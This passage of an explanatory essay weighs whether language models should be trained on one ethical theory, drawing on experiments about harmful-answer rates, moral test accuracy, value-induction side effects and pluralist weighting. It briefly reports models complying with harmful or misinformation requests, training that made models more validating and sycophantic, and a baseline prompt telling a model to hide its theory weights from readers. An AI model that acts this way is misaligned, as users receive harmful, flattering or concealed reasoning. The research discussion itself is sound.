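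If training works, a model trained on a theory's verdicts will also learn the ones that many people would reject. In *MoralReason*, for example, the utilitarian model's label in the case of the wounded enemy soldier was to kill him, so training rewarded that verdict.

The harmful requests that Del Pinal and colleagues used can't reveal this sort of error because, as they point out, all reasonable theories tend to recommend refusing them. The only hint of it in the results is that, after broad training, the subordinate model gave harmful answers to 24.1 percent of requests for misinformation, compared with 3.0 to 5.2 percent for the other three models. Under its constitution, the model should accept the user's guidance as the proper source of practical judgment, so it would plausibly be weakest when the user asks for something wrong.

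Models may avoid a theory's worst verdicts by not following it, as sometimes happened when Ding and colleagues prompted models with deontology. If trained models did the same, users would avoid some harsh advice, but the hospital would lose the consistency that made the theory attractive.

### Does accuracy fall on other moral tests?

In *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (September 2026), Arth Singh trained three models on the repeated prisoner's dilemma and then gave them 200 questions from ETHICS, half on commonsense morality and half on deontology. Singh used two moral rewards, one for moves that fit a deontological rule and one for moral reasoning, as graded by a judge model. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

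| Reward in training | Gemma 2 27B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 78.0 | 81.0 | 62.5 |
| The model's own points | 77.5 | 81.0 | 63.5 |
| Own points and moral moves | 66.5 | 83.0 | 63.0 |
| Own points and moral reasoning | 66.5 | 83.5 | 62.5 |

The largest model got 133 answers right after either kind of moral training, down from 156. This is probably a real loss, because the 95 percent confidence intervals for accuracy (71.8 to 83.2 before, 59.7 to 72.7 after) barely overlap. Almost all of the answers were readable, so formatting problems do not explain the drop. A second set of 27-billion-parameter models, trained under somewhat different conditions, also dropped to about 67 percent with moral rewards but stayed at 78 percent with random rewards.

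The 9-billion-parameter model gained at most five correct answers, which is well within chance. Llama's flat result is only weak evidence that the training is harmless, because Llama answered the deontology questions hardly better than guessing before training and so had little accuracy to lose.

It is unclear whether the theory caused the loss. The 27-billion-parameter model cooperated in more than 95 percent of rounds before any training, so there was rarely anything to correct. In the second set, the reward for moral moves applied to only 10 of 3,040 training samples, and accuracy still fell by 11 points. A model seems unlikely to learn a theory from so few rewards. Also, half of the test concerned duties, which a deontological reward is supposed to teach. The training did make the largest model much better at resisting hostile role instructions.

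Training without any ethical theory can change moral scores even more. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) started from an 8-billion-parameter model already trained on texts meant to teach compassion. The model scored 71.9 percent on a test of moral reasoning in English after further training on coding, and 46.4 percent after further training on general helpfulness. Researchers who find a lower moral score after theory training should therefore compare it with the score after the same amount of ordinary training, as Singh did.

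### How do the models behave in new kinds of case?

Because the training sets were narrow, Del Pinal and colleagues could test models on kinds of harm missing from their training. The table shows the percentage of the models' answers that were harmful. The first three columns cover all 240 test requests, and the last two cover only the 54 requests for misinformation, which the illegal-acts training left out.

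| Constitution | Broad training | Harassment only | Illegal acts only | Misinformation, broad training | Misinformation, illegal acts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtue ethics | 4.4 | 22.0 | 9.5 | 4.1 | 13.3 |
| Deontology | 6.3 | 22.8 | 10.2 | 3.0 | 15.2 |
| Consequentialism | 7.8 | 18.5 | 13.3 | 5.2 | 24.4 |
| Subordination | 15.8 | 35.8 | 19.4 | 24.1 | 28.9 |

Before safety training, the model gave harmful answers to 92.1 percent of all requests and 90.7 percent of misinformation requests. After deontological training that covered only refusals of illegal requests, the misinformation figure fell to 15.2 percent. Del Pinal and colleagues call this spread of refusals to other kinds of request "emergent alignment", the reverse of emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes a model misbehave in many other ways. They propose that a model learns to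 imitate many characters from internet text and that later training selects one of them.

This result suggests that a model trained on an ethical theory won't necessarily fail when the topic changes. But the experiment did not include a comparison with refusals written without any theory, which might have generalized just as well.

The best theory also depended on the training data and the test. After broad training, the virtue-ethics model was the safest, and the consequentialist and deontological models did not differ significantly from each other. After training on harassment alone, the consequentialist model was the safest, but after training on illegal acts alone, it did worse than the other two on misinformation. Del Pinal and colleagues conclude that developers should choose a constitution partly by how well its effects carry over to unfamiliar cases.

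That advice is sensible, but the evidence for the changes in ranking is weak. The researchers asked each of 240 questions five times, and their significance tests treat the 1,200 answers as independent, although a model that answers a question badly once will probably do so again. With so few questions, the gap between 18.5 and 22.0 percent could easily be due to chance. They also trained only one model for each constitution and training set.

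The models' answers about ethics are clearer evidence that the effects of training are hard to predict from the constitution alone. All three consequentialist models learned from the same constitution, yet they agreed with 13, 32 or 56 percent of the deontological statements, depending on which requests they had practised refusing. The deontological models also endorsed their own theory far more after narrow training than after broad training.

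Other side effects appear when developers train for a single trait. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) trained eight versions of three open models, with 8 to 13 billion parameters, toward each of fifteen values. Training for justice also brought out fairness, and training for any of the values made the models more validating, which can encourage sycophancy. Training for empathy, honesty or respect for the law made the models refuse more harmful requests. Training for creativity reduced these refusals, and did so more than training for violence or deception.

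The training data may explain part of the creativity result. The researchers used pairs of answers that raters had already compared, and always rewarded the answer that showed the chosen value. For creativity, raters had originally rejected about half of the rewarded answers, some perhaps for being harmful. But this can't be the whole explanation, because raters had also rejected more than half of the answers rewarded for empathy.

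### The argument against a single theory

The philosophical case against training a model on one theory can be put in three premises and a conclusion:

1. Every ethical theory has cases in which its verdict seems wrong.
2. No theory commands general agreement.
3. Training a model on a theory amplifies both problems.
4. Therefore, developers should not train a general adviser on one theory.

Defenders of a theory can respond in two ways to the premise that it gives wrong verdicts. They can argue that the theory is right and people's intuitions are mistaken, as widely shared moral intuitions have been before. Or they can amend the theory, which removes some bad verdicts but makes the answers of a model trained on it harder to predict. The constitutions in Del Pinal and colleagues' experiment illustrate this drawback. The deontological one starts with the rule that good outcomes never justify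 breaking a moral constraint, but ends by allowing exceptions in catastrophes. The consequentialist one accepts total welfare, average welfare or extra weight for the worst off, which can lead to different recommendations.

The premise about disagreement is hard to deny, but it doesn't show that every theory is false. Disagreement also counts against pluralism, since many philosophers reject it. The disagreement matters most for a chatbot that advises the public, because people would receive advice based on a theory they reject, perhaps without knowing it. It is much less of a problem for a hospital that tells its staff which principles its stock system follows.

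The premise about amplification has some mathematical support. Dierking and colleagues show that, under ideal reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the original model, if every answer on one side of a question earns at least $\Delta$ more reward than every answer on the other side, the odds of the favored side grow by a factor of at least

$$e^{\beta\Delta},$$

where a larger $\beta$ means a weaker penalty for drifting. With $\beta = 20$ and a reward gap of 0.15, the factor is about 20, so a model that was evenly split would choose the favored side about 95 percent of the time. A slight preference in the reward becomes an almost fixed habit in the model.

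Scale is another source of amplification. A utilitarian may hesitate when the theory implies she should do something terrible, and if she doesn't, she affects only a few people, whereas one model may give the same verdict to everyone who asks. Both forms of amplification assume that training makes the model follow the theory, which the evidence on trained and steered models leaves in doubt.

### What can be said for a single theory

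One reply is that a theory makes a model's judgments coherent and gives it reasons that people can dispute. Knoks and Slavkovik observe that an agent trained on human feedback has no real justification for its choices beyond having maximised its reward. People may accept "I thought it was the right thing to do" from someone who serves them a vegan lunch, but are less ready to accept it from a machine.

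This is a good argument for training models to give reasons, but a weaker one for training them on a theory. If, in most theories, some facts count for an action and others count against it, a model can say that a promise counts in favor of reporting without deciding whether promises matter in themselves. It can also weigh reasons consistently by treating similar cases alike. The theory adds a rule for settling conflicts, which is the part people disagree about.

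A second reply is that training on one theory should make a model more predictable. Del Pinal and colleagues give the example of an institution that acquires an agent advertised as utilitarian, which ought to be utilitarian in a wide range of situations. Developers could instead combine the best training examples for each kind of harm, using virtue ethics for cybercrime and deontology for misinformation. Del Pinal and colleagues worry that this might produce an "ethical Frankenstein" with several half-formed characters and no way to tell which will respond to a request about bullying. They have not tested such a mixture, and their own consequentialist models were not very predictable either.

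Perhaps the best reply is that a pluralist mixture also reflects someone's choice of how much weight each theory gets. In one of Yuan and colleagues' baselines, the prompt assigned percentages to deontology and utilitarianism and told the model to settle close cases in favor of the theory with the higher weight. It also told the model not to mention the weights in its answer, so the reader would not know about them.

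The same is true of mixtures produced by training. Dierking and colleagues propose that developers specify how often each perspective should appear, in a target distribution $q$, and penalise the model for departing from it. If ordinary training would produce perspective $s$ with probability $p(s)$, the best compromise is

$$p^{*}(s) \propto p(s)^{1-\alpha}\, q(s)^{\alpha},$$

where $\alpha$ runs from 0 (ignore the target) to 1 (match it exactly). If ordinary training leads to 95 percent deontological answers and the target is an even split, setting $\alpha = 0.5$ gives 81 percent. The method keeps minority perspectives from disappearing, but somebody still has to choose $q$ and $\alpha$.

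This reply shows that pluralists can't claim to be neutral, but it doesn't show that training on a single theory is better. Training on one theory also sets weights, giving 100 percent to that theory and zero to the rest. If a 50 percent weight on deontology is hard to justify, a 100 percent weight is even harder to justify.

### Both sides on the pharmacist's case

Three versions of the pharmacist's case show where the two positions differ. In all three, her colleague has taken medicine for an uninsured relative, and she has promised to report losses on the day she finds them. The verdicts below are the ones a utilitarian and a strict deontologist would probably give.

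| Version | Utilitarian model | Strictly deontological model |
|---|---|---|
| Two patients went without their medicine | Report today | Report today |
| The medicine was surplus, and nobody would ever find out | Say nothing | Report today |
| A report today would interrupt the relative's treatment before a legal supply arrives on Monday | Wait until Monday | Report today |

In the version where patients went without, the choice of theory makes no difference. In the other two versions, each model gives one verdict that many people would find wrong. The utilitarian model would allow dishonest records if nobody is affected, and the deontological model would interrupt a sick person's treatment rather than keep a promise a few days late. The hospital could predict both failures but would still have to accept them.

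Now suppose a mixture gives deontology the weight $w$ and utilitarianism $1-w$, and adds up how strongly each theory favors its option. With invented scores, deontology favors reporting by 4 points in both versions. Utilitarianism favors silence by 1 point in the surplus version and waiting by 6 points in the treatment version. The mixture recommends reporting when

$$4w > 1-w \quad\text{(surplus)}, \qquad 4w > 6(1-w) \quad\text{(treatment)},$$

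that is, when $w$ is above 0.2 in the surplus version and above 0.6 in the treatment version. Any weight between 0.2 and 0.6 therefore gives the same pair of verdicts, which is to report the surplus medicine and to wait until Monday when treatment is at stake. Many people would probably accept both.

Someone still has to choose the weights, but in this example people who disagree quite a lot about them could agree on what the pharmacist should do. The example depends on scores that put both theories on one scale, and producing such scores is the main difficulty with choosing by expected choiceworthiness. If utilitarianism favored waiting by only 2 points, reporting today would score higher in the mixture for any $w$ above one third.

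If the hospital wants predictability mainly so that a model never helps anyone falsify stock records, it can train the model on that rule and check it with a few hundred test requests. Utilitarians, deontologists and virtue ethicists can all support such a rule for a hospital pharmacy. But in deciding when to report her colleague, the pharmacist would find a fixed answer less useful than knowing that her promise is a reason to report today and the relative's treatment is a reason to wait until Monday.
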